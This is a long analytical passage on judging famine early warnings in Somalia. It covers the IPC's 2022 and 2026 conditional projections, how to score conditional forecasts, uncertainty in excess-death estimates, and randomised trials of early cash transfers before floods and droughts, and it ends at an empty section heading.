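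The projection assumed a fifth failed rainy season, very high food prices, worsening conflict, and continuing cholera and measles. It also assumed that 30,000 to 40,000 people would arrive in Baidoa every month, that health, water and nutrition services would expand little, and that food aid would collapse as money for cash payments ran out. In Baidoa, planned aid would reach 62% of people in October but only 16% in November and 13% in December. In Burhakaba, coverage would fall from 64% to 6%.

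The committee's assumption about aid was a forecast of what donors would do. It published that forecast in a report urging donors to act differently, so it was trying to prevent what it had assumed.

The committee gave no overall probability of famine. A regional climate forum had put the chance of failed rains at 65%, so if famine depended on the rains failing, its probability was at most 65%, before allowing for the other assumptions. Famine could still have been the most likely outcome, but it was far from certain.

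### One member's dissent

One committee member accepted the projection for rural people but not for displaced people. The member pointed out that their death rate was only about half the threshold, even though the July survey covered the peak of a cholera outbreak and suspected cholera accounted for two-thirds of the deaths. Cholera was now subsiding, a measles outbreak had ended, and most of the two districts' health and water services were in Baidoa town, close to the camps. The member thought it implausible that the death rate would double without a new and very deadly outbreak.

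The dissent gives the April death rate among the displaced as 1.0, but the main part of the same review gives 1.0 for rural residents and 0.77 for the displaced. The dissent's figure makes the July rate look almost unchanged, whereas the lower figure means the rate rose by 44% in three months. At that growth rate, it would have passed the threshold in December, within the projection period. The surveys were too small to rule out chance as the cause of the rise, but the trend supports the dissent less than its April figure suggests.

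FSNAU surveyed the same groups again in October. The brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

| Deaths per 10,000 people a day | July 2022 | October 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rural residents | 1.69 (1.04 to 2.75) | 1.16 (0.83 to 1.67) |
| Displaced people in Baidoa | 1.11 (0.75 to 1.64) | 1.84 (1.24 to 2.73) |

The dissenting member correctly predicted that the death rate among displaced people would stay below two, but it only narrowly did, and the reasoning behind the prediction failed because there was a new measles outbreak. Families attributed 60% of the deaths to suspected measles. The whole committee had expected famine among rural residents, but their death rate fell.

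Migration may explain part of this contrast. Families with the sickest children tended to leave the countryside for the camps, which would lower the rural rate and raise the rate among displaced people. Surveyors also asked about deaths over the previous 60 days, so some deaths reported in the camps had happened at home or on the road. The simple average of the two rates rose only from 1.40 to 1.50, though the true combined rate depends on the size of each group. It is therefore hard to say that anyone judged one group better than the other.

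### Checking the assumptions in December

The IPC committee revisited its September assumptions in its next review, dated 2 December 2022. The review's summary covers four of the seven: aid, rain, prices and epidemics. Readers can check the other three against its detailed findings.

| Assumed in September | Found by early December |
| --- | --- |
| Rainfall significantly below average | Below average, but less severe than forecast |
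| Food prices stay very high or rise | Most levelled off at a high level; water kept getting dearer |
| 30,000 to 40,000 arrivals in Baidoa a month, with a likely spike late in the year | Arrivals peaked around September, then slowed |
| More conflict | Fighting intensified in other regions; no major recent fighting reported in Baidoa |
| Cholera and measles continue, perhaps with a resurgence | A deadly measles outbreak |
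| Food aid falls sharply in November and December | Food aid rose, to 94% of people in Baidoa and 105% in Burhakaba over the quarter |
| Little expansion of health, water and nutrition services | Uneven expansion; vaccination came late and sanitation stayed inadequate |

The largest difference between the warnings and what followed was in food aid. The exact figures are doubtful, since aid can't reach 105% of a population unless someone miscounted the population or counted some recipients twice. The committee also finished its work on 1 December, so a figure for the whole quarter must either include aid that agencies had only planned or leave December out. But these problems are too small to make a collapse in aid look like a large increase.

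It is less clear whether the assumption about rain failed. One estimate in the review predicted that the season's rainfall would be 25% below average, while a passage on groundwater put it at about 50% below. In September the committee had written "significantly below average" without giving a number. Either figure could fit, so an evaluator could reasonably mark the assumption as met.

### Did aid avert famine?

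The committee credited local communities and aid agencies with keeping Baidoa and Burhakaba out of famine, and described even worse outcomes as "only temporarily averted". But it said it had not tried to assess the impact of the response. The official account is therefore an inference from the order of events. Experts projected famine assuming that aid would fall, but aid rose and famine did not come.

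The October survey is weak evidence for this account because it mostly measured deaths in August and September, and the cut in aid was not due until November. Deaths in that survey could have been just as low if the cut had gone ahead. The committee had expected conditions to be worst towards the end of the year, but it finished its review a month before the October to December period ended, so its finding for that period was partly a forecast.

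Mogadishu offers a rough comparison. The December review also covered displaced people there, who lived through the same months with far less food aid.

| | Baidoa | Mogadishu |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People reached by food aid, April–June to July–September | 43% to 65% | 8% to 11% |
| Displaced households with moderate hunger, July to October | 86% to 68% | 39% to 61% |
| Displaced children with acute malnutrition (weight for height), July to October | 28.6% to 21.2% | 26.6% to 24.5% |
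| Deaths among the displaced, per 10,000 a day, July to October | 1.11 to 1.84 | 0.87 to 1.48 |

Moderate hunger fell in Baidoa and rose in Mogadishu, as we would expect if food aid helped. Deaths rose by about two-thirds in both. The simplest reading is that food aid eased hunger but did not stop the diseases that were killing people. Mogadishu is a poor guide to what would have happened in Baidoa without aid, because it is a large city where more people had fled fighting. The aid figures for Baidoa also include residents as well as the displaced, and the surveys are too small to measure the rises in deaths precisely. Even so, we can learn more about aid from this comparison than from the lack of famine in Baidoa alone.

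Other evidence from Baidoa is less favourable to the official account. Between April and July 2022, aid agencies raised the number of people they reached there from 210,000 to 380,000, but conditions kept getting worse. By October, after a further increase in aid, the share of rural households with very severe hunger had risen from 2% to 10%. The committee thought conditions would have been even worse without the aid, which may be true, though nobody observed it.

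Rain that was poor but not disastrous is a rival explanation to the extra aid. Some displaced men went home to plant, and the price of sorghum fell in September and October, though it was still two to three times its long-term average. These changes came at the same time as the aid, so the surveys can't separate the effects of the two.

The projection may also have been too high even on its own assumptions. The committee had expected extreme hunger to spread from almost no households to more than a fifth within months, and its main precedent was a single famine. Seyffer and colleagues found that projections for Somalia overestimated hunger most near the end of droughts and just after them. But a tendency across many forecasts can't show whether this one was too high.

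Food aid probably kept many households from extreme hunger. No one knows whether famine would have come without it, because the projection was for a season in which aid collapsed, which did not happen. The IPC has recorded no famine in Somalia since, so no later finding has settled the question.

The committee also forecast much correctly that is easy to miss because no famine occurred. In September it had described an alternative in which no area quite reached famine, but the crisis affected twice as many people as in 2011 and lasted longer, so total deaths could be as high. For example, a population of 100,000 that loses two people per 10,000 a day for 90 days has 1,800 deaths. A population of 200,000 that loses 1.5 per 10,000 a day for 180 days has 5,400 deaths without reaching the famine threshold. Comparing phases alone would rank the second crisis as less severe.

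### The projection that the committee would not endorse

In November 2022 the working group moved its famine projection to April–June 2023 and extended it to displaced people in Mogadishu. This time the committee declined to endorse the projection, citing uncertainty about rain, prices, displacement, disease and funding.

Some of the numbers were similar to September's. Forecasters gave a 62% chance that the April–June rains would be in the driest third of past seasons, compared with the earlier 65% chance of failed rains. Planned food aid covered 14% of people in Baidoa, compared with the 13% to 16% that the committee had expected for November and December. The main difference was that the new period began four months after the review, whereas the old one had begun within weeks. The committee thought it was too early to estimate how dry the season would be. It may also have learned that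 aid plans can change quickly, though it did not give this as a reason.

The committee suggested that the working group could publish the projection itself, provided it stated its assumptions clearly and put numbers on them. The committee also called famine "a strong possibility" if agencies did not increase funding and services, especially for health and sanitation.

Famine did not follow. FEWS NET's *Multiple areas across the south face a risk of Famine* (2026) reports that drought brought parts of Somalia to the brink of famine in 2022–23 and that favourable rains came afterwards. An ordinary tally would count the working group's projection as a false alarm but would leave out both the committee's refusal and its statement about a strong possibility. A forecaster who abstains from the hardest cases can therefore have a better record than one who attempts them, so evaluators should report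 how often each abstained.

### 2026: the flood that did not come

Analysts issued two conditional warnings for the Bay region in 2026. The first, in May, was about rural people in Burhakaba. FSNAU's *2026 Jilaal Impact IPC Analyses* (2026) described a risk of famine in the worst case, if the April–June rains failed. In the main projection for the same months, the IPC (2026) put nobody in Phase 5.

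The rains were below average, but the worst case did not occur. FSNAU's *A New Risk of Famine Arises* (2026) reports that acute malnutrition among children in Burhakaba fell from 37.1% in April to 22.6% in August, and attributes most of the improvement to expanded health and nutrition aid and better access to food. Because the rains did not fail and aid also increased, this case is ambiguous in the same way as 2022.

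The second warning is easier to interpret. On 23 September FSNAU published the IPC's finding that displaced people in Baidoa faced a risk of famine between October and December. Famine could occur if El Niño, which tends to bring heavy rain to Somalia late in the year, caused more flooding and displacement than analysts expected. On 25 November the IPC withdrew the warning because the extreme flooding had not happened and was unlikely before the end of the year. The displaced people in Baidoa stayed in Phase 4.

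Aid can't explain why this worst case didn't occur, because it required a flood, which food aid could not have prevented. There was also very little food aid, which FSNAU had expected to reach less than 0.5% of Somalia's people in those months. The response therefore can't be credited with the lack of famine. It would also be wrong to call the warning a false alarm, because the analysts never said that famine would come without the flood.

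### Scoring a conditional forecast

A conditional warning contains two claims, one about how likely the condition is and one about how likely famine is if the condition holds and no extra aid comes. Evaluators need to score them separately.

Suppose forecasters issue 40 warnings that severe flooding would lead to famine, and each time they give flooding a 25% chance. Flooding comes ten times. Donors send extra aid after four of the floods, and no famine follows. Little aid comes after the other six, and famine follows four of them.

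Flooding came exactly as often as the forecasters had predicted, and two-thirds of the floods without extra aid led to famine. An evaluator who counts only famines misses this, gets four out of 40, or 10%, and may conclude that the forecasters are alarmist. If aid did no harm, between four and eight of the ten floods would have led to famine without it, because all or none of the four floods that were followed by extra aid might otherwise have led to famine.

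The 30 seasons without flooding and the four aided floods all ended without famine, but evaluators should treat them differently. A warning can't change the weather, so the 30 seasons belong in the score for the flood forecasts. Leaving them out of the famine score does not distort it, as long as we use that score only to judge what happens after a flood. But donors often respond to the warning and tend to send aid to the worst places, so leaving out the four aided floods may make the forecasters' claim about famine look weaker than it was.

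On this approach, Baidoa in 2026 is one case in which severe flooding did not occur, and it gives no evidence about whether flooding would have led to famine. Burhakaba in 2026 should be scored the same way for its rains. The 2011 warning supports both claims, because the rains failed and famine followed, with little aid to prevent it. The 2022 projection is harder to score, because the change in aid was at least partly a response to the warning, while the change in rain was not.

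Evaluators can't score even the weather part of the Baidoa warning precisely, because the September summary did not define the worst case in numbers or give its probability. It gave a 75% chance that El Niño would be stronger than any since 1950, but that forecast concerns the ocean, not the extent of flooding in Baidoa. FEWS NET came closer to a testable condition in June, when it tied its own warning for the region to flooding as severe and widespread as in 1997 or 2019. Evaluators can later check the extent of flooding against maps from those years.

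Evaluators should also score the warning as first published. When the IPC withdrew the Baidoa warning, about five weeks of the forecast period remained and the danger had largely passed. If only the final version counted, forecasters could improve their record by withdrawing every warning that was about to fail. Evaluators should score the withdrawal separately, as a forecast that famine was no longer a risk before the end of the year.

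### Where hindsight enters

A review of assumptions can establish that a projection was never tested, as in Somalia in 2022, when aid rose instead of collapsing. It can also help forecasters improve by showing which expectations were wrong. But it can't establish that famine would have occurred if every assumption had held, because those conditions never occurred.

Such reviews also make it easy to excuse a failed forecast. The 2022 projection had seven assumptions. If each had an 80% chance of holding and they were independent, all seven would hold only 21% of the time. Nearly four times in five, at least one would fail, and a forecaster could use that to explain why a predicted famine did not occur. A failed assumption excuses the forecast only if it was important enough to change the outcome, and people who already know the outcome are poorly placed to judge this.

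The same six people sat on the committee in September and December 2022, so they were reviewing their own work. Nothing in the December review suggests bad faith, and it reports the measles outbreak as plainly as the increase in aid. But in September the committee had not ranked its assumptions or said how wrong each could be before the projection changed. It therefore had to decide afterwards that below-average rain was different enough from what it had assumed to change the projection.

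Reviewers also tend to look for failed assumptions only when the forecast fails. After a correctly predicted famine, they have less reason to ask whether the forecast relied on the right causes. War contributed to the 2011 famine, for example, so forecasters who learn from that successful prediction might give rain too much weight next time. Reviewers could reduce this bias by checking assumptions after every warning, and by having someone who does not yet know what happened to hunger and deaths judge which assumptions held.

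Forecasters can state in advance which conditions would change their forecast. In September 2022 the committee could have written, for example, that it would no longer expect famine in Baidoa if food aid reached at least 60% of people in November and December, or if rainfall was above 80% of average. Critics could then have disputed those numbers before anyone knew how the season would end.

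## Estimating deaths years after the warning

The IPC found no famine in Somalia in 2022, but we can't tell from that finding how many people died. An estimate of deaths gives evaluators an outcome other than the analysts' own phases. Somalia has no reliable register of deaths and last held a census in 1975, so researchers have to estimate afterwards how many people died. Francesco Checchi, an epidemiologist at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine (LSHTM), and his colleagues have done this for each of the country's last three droughts.

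### From household surveys to a national toll

The estimates start from household surveys, which aid agencies run mainly to measure malnutrition. Interviewers ask who was living in the household at the start of a recall period, usually three to six months earlier, and who has been born, died, arrived or left since. A typical survey in Somalia covers 500 households, averaging 5.3 members, over 93 days, or about 246,000 person-days. Ten deaths in such a survey would give a rate of 0.41 per 10,000 people a day, and one more would raise the rate by 0.04. The estimated rate for the whole country rose by only 0.05 during 2022, from 0.33 to 0.38, so no single survey could have detected the rise.

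Surveys also miss many districts and months. To fill these gaps, Checchi, Testa and colleagues (*A method for small-area estimation of population mortality*, 2022) fit a model that relates deaths in surveyed households to things agencies record more widely, such as armed clashes, measles cases and admissions of malnourished children. They then use those records to predict the death rate where nobody did a survey. They check the model by holding back some of the surveys and seeing how well it predicts their results.

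Warsame, Frison and Checchi (2023), in *Drought, armed conflict and population mortality in Somalia, 2014–2018*, found that frequent clashes were associated with a death rate 1.60 times as high, and reported measles with one 1.27 times as high. A district with both would have about twice the death rate of an otherwise similar district with neither (1.60 × 1.27 = 2.03). More malaria was associated with fewer deaths, perhaps because rain increases both mosquitoes and harvests. The model can therefore be used to predict deaths, but not to explain what causes them.

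The last step is to subtract the deaths that would have happened anyway. In its simplest form,

excess deaths = (actual death rate − normal death rate) × population × days.

### The choice of a normal death rate

In March 2023, LSHTM, UNICEF and WHO's *From insight to action* gave the first estimates for the new drought, based on 238 surveys. The drought caused 43,000 excess deaths in 2022 if the normal death rate was that of 2015–2016, or 24,200 if it was that of 2019–2021. The first figure is 78% higher, although both use the same estimate of total deaths. UNICEF's *New study finds that 43,000 “excess deaths” may have occurred in 2022* (2023) gave only the higher figure.

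The estimated toll is this sensitive to the normal death rate because the rise in deaths was small relative to the population. Among about 17 million people, 43,000 excess deaths in a year is about 0.07 per 10,000 people a day, and 24,200 is about 0.04. Changing the normal rate by 0.03, roughly a tenth of its value, therefore changes the estimate by nearly 19,000 deaths.

Neither baseline is clearly right. Drought was limited in 2015–2016, but other conditions may have changed since. The years 2019–2021 are more recent, but the previous drought lasted into 2019, so using them as the baseline may mean counting some crisis deaths as normal.

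*Drought-attributable mortality in Somalia, 2015–2024* (Ouchtar, Ali and colleagues, 2026) compared a longer period, January 2022 to June 2024, with two baselines. It found 71,100 excess deaths relative to January 2015 to July 2016, and 104,700 relative to January 2020 to July 2021. The more recent baseline gives the higher toll, the reverse of the 2023 result. Leaving out 2019 may partly explain this, but the team also changed its model, set of surveys and population figures.

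More surveys would not settle which baseline to use, because nobody can observe Somalia in 2022 without the drought. Excess deaths are the deaths that occurred, with aid, minus those expected without the drought. A donor also needs an estimate of the untreated outcome, which is how many people would have died in the drought without aid. A toll of 43,000 excess deaths is compatible with aid having saved 5,000 lives or 100,000. Ouchtar and colleagues could not isolate the effect of aid because, despite considerable efforts, they could not get good data on who received food, cash or health care.

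### The forecast for early 2023

The March 2023 study also forecast between 18,100 and 34,200 excess deaths for January to June 2023, using three scenarios in which conditions steadily improved, stayed at their recent average or steadily worsened. LSHTM promised later estimates of what happened in those six months in *Somalia drought deaths ‘could exceed’ 2017-18 levels, forecasts show* (2023).

The fifth and final report in the series, published in January 2025, put the toll at 71,100 from January 2022 to June 2024, according to UNICEF's *New study estimates that 71,000 drought-related “excess” deaths may have occurred* (2025). This total does not confirm the forecast. Subtracting the earlier estimate of 43,000 for 2022 leaves 28,100, which is inside the forecast range, but that remainder covers 18 months instead of six, and the researchers had also re-estimated 2022.

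Ouchtar and colleagues reached the same total and divided it by year. They estimated 36,200 excess deaths in 2022, 38,500 in 2023, and 3,600 fewer deaths than normal in the first half of 2024. The forecast range would contain the later estimate if 47% to 89% of the excess deaths in 2023 came in the first half of that year. That is plausible, since the excess had disappeared by early 2024, but the published estimates do not separate the two halves of 2023, so nobody can use them to score the forecast.

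The model works month by month and its code is public, so someone could calculate the missing figure. It would still be a weak test because the 95% interval for 2023 alone runs from 2,500 to 65,600 deaths, and closely related models produced both the forecast and the later estimate. The researchers also said their scenarios were not predictions. A better test would put the actual conditions of early 2023 into the original model, then compare the result with surveys from those months. SIMAD University's *AI-Enabled Mortality Forecasting for Somalia* describes a newer project that also produces scenarios. Evaluators could test those in the same way if the university archives each forecast and its inputs.

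### The famine toll published in 2013

The estimate of deaths in the 2010–2012 famine came too late to affect the response. In *Mortality among populations of southern and central Somalia*, Checchi and Robinson (2013) estimated 258,000 excess deaths between October 2010 and April 2012, equal to 4.6% of the population. About half of those who died were children under five. FSNAU and FEWS NET, which had issued the warnings, commissioned the study. It appeared on 2 May 2013, 22 months after the UN first declared famine and a year after the excess deaths had largely ended. The UN issued no running estimate of deaths during the emergency.

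The study could still inform later decisions, especially about timing. Under its main baseline, deaths began to rise above normal in October 2010, nine months before famine was declared. Under two other baselines, the rise began in December. Surveys covered little of the period before May 2011, so the evidence for this early rise comes mainly from the model. Checchi and Robinson recommended holding each year's first surveys between February and April rather than in June and July.

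Their model also gives some evidence about aid. When wages bought very little food, death rates were much higher where the World Food Programme was absent. The agency had withdrawn well before the drought, so its absence was not a response to the hunger, which makes this comparison more informative than most between aided and unaided places. But the insecurity that kept agencies out could also have raised death rates, and the model accounts for insecurity only through recorded clashes.

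### Most deaths came outside the famine areas

LSHTM, UNICEF and WHO concluded that most drought deaths in 2022 occurred outside the small areas in Phase 5, among the much larger population that spent long periods in Phases 3 and 4. No famine was confirmed that year, so "Phase 5" here must refer to areas with a famine projection or to groups of households in Catastrophe. The model estimates deaths by district and can't count them by household phase.

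The regional figures still support the conclusion. The famine projection of September 2022 covered only parts of the Bay region. Ouchtar and colleagues estimated 36,200 excess deaths that year, of which 6,800 were in Bay, so more than four-fifths were elsewhere. Banadir, the capital's region, had 14,400. Their model was inaccurate in Bay, but only a large underestimate there would change the result. Bay also had one of the highest death rates in the country, so the projection did identify a dangerous place, but too few people lived there to account for most of the deaths.

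Deaths can also rise before an area reaches the phases that get the most attention. Warsame and colleagues estimated 44,700 excess deaths in the drought of 2017–2018, although the death rate rose by only about 15%. They concluded that excess deaths occur even in Phase 3, whereas the IPC's phase descriptions include them only from Phase 4.

Judging a warning system only by whether it predicts famine can favor the worse system. For Somalia in 2022, a system that never projected famine would score perfectly even if it missed the wider crisis that killed tens of thousands of people, while one that projected famine in Bay would have a false alarm even if it correctly warned of Phases 3 and 4 across the country.

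Evaluators could instead check whether places with worse projections later had more excess deaths. For 2017–2018, Warsame and colleagues plotted each region's excess death rate against the share of people whom analysts had projected to be in Phase 3 or 4, and saw a rough correlation, which they judged only by eye. Projections are rarely tested against anything other than a later phase. The pattern was weaker in 2022–2024, when the north-east had relatively few excess deaths despite severe food insecurity. Herders there may have coped better by moving, or aid may have arrived at a better time. Either would weaken the correlation even if the projections were sound.

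### What the uncertainty intervals leave out

Excess deaths are a small difference between two large numbers, total deaths and baseline deaths. Ouchtar and colleagues estimated that 612,600 people died in Somalia from January 2022 to June 2024 and that 71,100 of those deaths (12%) were excess. If their estimate of total deaths were 5% too high and their baseline were correct, their estimate of excess deaths would be too high by about 31,000.

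| Period | Main estimate | 95% interval | With other baselines | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2010 to April 2012 | 258,000 | 244,000 to 273,000 | 163,600 and 195,500 | Checchi and Robinson |
| 2017–2018 | 44,700 | 37,600 to 52,000 | 19,400 and 163,800 | Warsame and colleagues |
| January 2022 to June 2024 | 71,100 | 28,200 to 125,100 | 104,700 | Ouchtar and colleagues |

For the first two droughts, the estimates with other baselines fall far outside the interval. The interval accounts for random error in the data and the model, but not for uncertainty in the baseline assumptions. The 2017–2018 interval of 37,600 to 52,000 deaths is therefore much narrower than the range of plausible tolls.

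The newest interval is much wider, partly because the team included uncertainty about the population. Warsame and colleagues put the 2018 population at 13.5 million, while the figures Ouchtar and colleagues give imply about 16 million. At the same excess death rate, the higher figure would raise the estimated death toll by nearly a fifth.

Errors in the model also matter more in a mild, widespread crisis than in a famine. Checchi and Robinson expected their model to estimate the death rate to within 0.5 deaths per 10,000 people a day in about 77% of cases. That was good enough in 2011, when the rate peaked at around 2.5, compared with a normal rate of 0.5 to 0.8. In 2022 the average excess was below 0.1, so an error of that size would obscure the excess in any one district. The national total is useful only if errors largely cancel out across districts and months.

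Later revisions have changed some conclusions. In 2023 the researchers thought the new drought was at least as deadly as the previous one. Ouchtar and colleagues now estimate slightly more excess deaths for the earlier drought (79,600 from January 2017 to June 2019), though the intervals for the two estimates overlap almost entirely.

The estimated share of children changed even more. UNICEF reported in 2025 that children under five accounted for about 40% of the 71,100 deaths, but Ouchtar and colleagues put their share of the same total at 91%. They modelled child deaths separately from all deaths, and the two sets of results are hard to reconcile. For the first half of 2024, they estimated 10,100 more child deaths than normal but 3,600 fewer deaths overall, which would require 13,700 fewer deaths than normal among people aged five or over. The team acknowledges that separate modelling may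 exaggerate the share of children.

### Deaths that surveys miss

Recall surveys miss deaths in households that no longer exist, either because disease killed everyone or because the survivors split up and joined relatives. Suppose that among 100 households of five people, four households lose one member each and two lose everyone. Fourteen people have died, but interviewers can reach only the 98 remaining households and will hear of only four deaths. This survivor bias is probably worst in a famine, when more households die out or break up.

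Families may also leave out babies who died, because of stigma or grief. Warsame and colleagues calculated that if surveys missed half of all deaths among young children, the true excess toll for that age group would be about double their estimate. Surveyors also reached few people in some densely populated parts of southern and central Somalia, probably because of insecurity. Ouchtar and colleagues think that, on balance, their estimates are more likely too low than too high.

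However, an outside survey found a lower death rate than Ouchtar and colleagues' model implies. IMPACT Initiatives' *Mortality rates in Somalia* (2025) estimated 0.24 deaths per 10,000 people a day nationally in early 2024, with an interval of 0.21 to 0.27, compared with about 0.3 from the model. Either the model's estimate is too high, or families forgot some deaths over the survey's recall period of about five months.

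The Covid-19 pandemic shows that the model can miss deaths altogether. Some of the same researchers had used satellite images of cemeteries to estimate that burials in Mogadishu rose by about half during the first wave, with 4,000 to 11,000 excess deaths. The new model shows no rise. The household surveys had not detected one either, and none of the model's predictors was likely to track Covid-19. An unfamiliar disease that spread during a drought could go unnoticed in the same way.

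Recording deaths as they happen avoids much of the recall problem. Adam et al. (2025) did this among displaced people in Banadir and found 0.64 deaths per 10,000 people a day. They also interviewed relatives about each person's final illness, a method called verbal autopsy, and found that the leading causes of death were severe malnutrition, respiratory infections and diarrhoeal diseases. This kind of recording covers only selected communities, and Checchi and Robinson caution that it tends to catch a smaller share of deaths as time passes. An apparent fall in deaths after aid arrives may therefore partly reflect worse recording.

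## Trials of acting on a forecast

The estimates of deaths in Somalia could not show how many lives aid had saved. A trial can measure the effect of aid by comparing people who received it with people who did not. If the groups were alike to begin with, the average outcome among people without aid is roughly what the others would have experienced without it. The trial cannot show what would have happened to any one household.

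Most of the relevant studies are about anticipatory action, in which an agency agrees in advance on a trigger, a plan and a source of money, then pays out, usually in cash, when a forecast crosses the trigger threshold. A trial tests the forecast, the trigger and the aid together. Early cash helps more than later cash only if the forecast was right, the trigger fired in time, the money arrived quickly and people could do something useful with it. A good result means that all of this worked on one occasion, while a null result doesn't show which part failed. The trial also tests the forecast much less than the cash, because even thousands of households provide only one observation of whether the forecast was right if they live along one river and share one flood.

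### Cash before the Bangladesh floods of July 2020

In July 2020 the World Food Programme (WFP) sent 4,500 taka, about two weeks' spending on food, to 23,434 poor households along the Jamuna River in northern Bangladesh. The first trigger was met on 4 July, when forecasts gave more than a 50% chance of a flow expected once in five years. WFP then began phoning households on old aid lists to check their details. On 11 July the five-day forecast predicted water at least 0.85 metres above the official danger level, which released the money. WFP sent most of it between 14 and 16 July, just before the predicted peak on the 17th. In the 2019 floods, cash had arrived 100 days after the peak.

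WFP did not assign the payments at random. It had time to contract only one mobile-money company, bKash, which held about 40% of the market. Staff reached about 38,000 of the 40,000 listed households and paid those that could give an active bKash account. The rest used a rival company or had a bKash account that had lapsed, for example after six months without use or three wrong PINs. Pople, Hill and colleagues used these unpaid households as the comparison group in *The Importance of Being Early* (2024), a revision of their 2021 paper *Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response*. Ten to twelve weeks after the payments, they surveyed 6,803 households selected for payment and 2,235 that WFP had excluded.

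Children had eaten at least three meals the day before in about 83% of the paid households and 80% of the unpaid ones. Average life satisfaction on a ten-point scale was 2.4 in the paid households and 2.0 in the others. Paid households had lost fewer animals and crops, and 21% of them had moved livestock out of the flood's way, compared with 17% of unpaid households. The cash had no clear effect on adults' diets, borrowing or money sent by relatives. A smaller survey five months after the flood found that the unpaid households had caught up in children's meals and life satisfaction, but that adults' diets were now better in the paid households.

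The most striking result is also one of the least certain. In the later survey, 29% of unpaid households recalled that an adult had gone a whole day without food during the flood, and paid households were 52% less likely to report this. Respondents were recalling events from five months earlier and knew whether WFP had paid them. Anticipation Hub's summary of the 2021 version of the study gives a reduction of only 36%.

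The comparison is fair if having an active account with the right company was mostly luck, and there is good reason to think it was. Among the unpaid households, 94% had a digital wallet, and the two groups used phones and mobile money about equally. The paid households lived in slightly flimsier houses, but slightly more of their respondents had finished primary school. People who keep their accounts in order, or quickly reactivate a lapsed one, may also prepare better for floods. Pople and colleagues therefore looked separately at households paid on the first day, before most people could have reactivated an account, and found almost the same effects.

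Nobody surveyed the households before the flood, so nobody can check whether both groups were eating equally well in June. Households that got no money were also less likely to answer the survey. Under pessimistic assumptions about the missing answers, the effects on children's meals and lost assets remain, but those on life satisfaction and preparations could be due to chance. Seeing their neighbours get money may also have made people who got none feel worse, which would exaggerate the effect on life satisfaction.

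The study is reasonable evidence that early cash is better than no cash, but it doesn't show that early cash is better than later cash. Pople and colleagues had planned to compare early recipients with households that WFP paid after the flood, but they dropped the comparison when they learned that WFP had selected those households differently. They did find that adults ate better for each day earlier that the cash came, but the gain was only 0.005 standard deviations a day and was no longer statistically significant after they corrected for the number of outcomes tested.

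### Early cash against later cash

Donors usually send some aid after a disaster anyway, so they need to know what they gain by sending it sooner. *Fast Action for Floods* (Christian, Dunsch and colleagues, 2025) reports randomised trials of earlier aid in Nepal and Bangladesh, and *Anticipatory cash transfer for climate resilience* (Balana, Adeyanju and colleagues, 2023) reports one in north-east Nigeria. An older trial in Niger tested whether earlier cash reduced child malnutrition (Sibson, Grijalva‐Eternod and colleagues, 2018, *Findings from a cluster randomised trial of unconditional cash transfers in Niger*). In each trial, the early and late groups received the same total amount.

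| Trial | Early cash | Later cash | While only the early group had cash | After both groups had cash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nepal, 2022: 138 villages, $115 | From two days after the flood peak | About six weeks after the peak | Better diet | No clear difference |
| Bangladesh, 2024: 300 villages, $41 | Two days before the peak | About a month after the peak | Less cutting back on food, more savings, less borrowing | Almost no difference |
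| Nigeria, 2022: 1,450 households, about $450 | Before the flood | Early November | No survey | No difference in food or well-being, but more investment |
| Niger, 2015: 39 villages, £144 | From April | From June | More households with enough food | No difference in child malnutrition |

In Nepal, the trigger fired on 8 October, the river peaked on the 9th and the first cash arrived on the 11th. The trial therefore tested fast relief and can't show what people would have done with money before the flood. For Bangladesh, the paper gives two dates for the trigger, 18 June and 4 July, so it is unclear whether the money took about two weeks to go out or went out at once.

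On average across the two countries, the early group scored 1.1 points higher on a measure of diet, a gain of 2.4%. They also cut back less on food and reported less anxiety and depression and greater life satisfaction. Christian and colleagues found no effect on earnings at that stage. The differences disappeared once the later group had also received its money.

Early cash may have made people better off for a while without leaving them worse off later, or it may only have moved the same benefit forward. If it had only moved the benefit forward, the later group, with fresh cash, should have been about 1.1 points ahead in the second survey. Instead, the early group was still ahead by 0.9 points, with a 95% interval from 0.4 points behind to 2.2 points ahead. This rules out a full reversal and supports Christian and colleagues, who call the result a pure gain. But the gain is small. Humphrey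 and Kurtz (2026), in *Early Aid, Livelihood Protection, or Both?*, a review for the charity Mercy Corps, conclude from the same convergence that the overall benefit "may be modest at best".

The Nigerian trial had different results. Humphrey and Kurtz report no significant difference in food consumption, spending or well-being between the groups paid early and later. But the aid organisation IRC, which ran the scheme, reports in *Impacts of anticipatory cash to small-holder farmers and livestock owners* that 57% of the early group invested in farm equipment, livestock or similar assets, compared with 44% of the later group. The early group also did more to prepare, such as harvesting early and storing food. The gap in investment is hard to interpret because some of the later group may not have had time to invest. A long flood season delayed their payments by about two months, and the final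 survey came only about a month after they were paid.

In Niger, Sibson and colleagues found that starting cash transfers in April instead of June did not reduce acute malnutrition, one of the three famine criteria. The odds that a child in a recipient household was malnourished were 1.09 times as high in the early group, with an interval from 0.77 to 1.55. Malnutrition stayed high in both groups even though people had more food, probably because malaria and other fevers increased. Similarly, displaced people in Baidoa in 2022 had less hunger but more deaths, many of them from suspected measles.

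This null result supports only a narrow conclusion. The researchers measured children before the first payment and after the last, so they would have missed a temporary improvement in May. They had designed the trial to detect a difference of seven percentage points and could easily have missed a smaller one. Because the total was the same, an earlier start meant smaller monthly payments.

A newer trial in Niger comes closest to famine early warning, because it tested cash released by a satellite-based drought trigger. *The Earlier the Better?* compares large payments before the lean season, ordinary aid during it, and smaller payments all year. Early payments improved economic welfare and psychological well-being more than ordinary aid did, both before and during the lean season. The differences did not last beyond the season, and the timing had no visible effect on livelihoods.

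Humphrey and Kurtz suggest that early cash protects livelihoods when the threat is severe, the payment is large and people know what to do with it. This fits the results from Nigeria, and from Mongolia, where $236 before an extreme winter helped poorer herders save their animals. But the trials with large payments also took place in different countries and against different hazards, so nobody can separate these explanations, and Humphrey and Kurtz acknowledge that the trials were not designed to test the role of severity. Better evidence on payment size comes from Somalia, where the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization randomly assigned households to receive either $210 at once or three monthly payments of $70 before a forecast drought. Only the single payment significantly reduced livestock losses. The trial compared ways of paying, so it can't show whether acting on the forecast was better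 than waiting.

According to Anticipation Hub, a WFP review found that anticipatory action reduced harmful ways of coping in 11 of 14 studies. A count like this does not separate the benefit of receiving cash from the benefit of receiving it early. A study that compares early cash with no cash can count as positive even if the same cash would have done as much good a month later.

### When a warning is worth acting on

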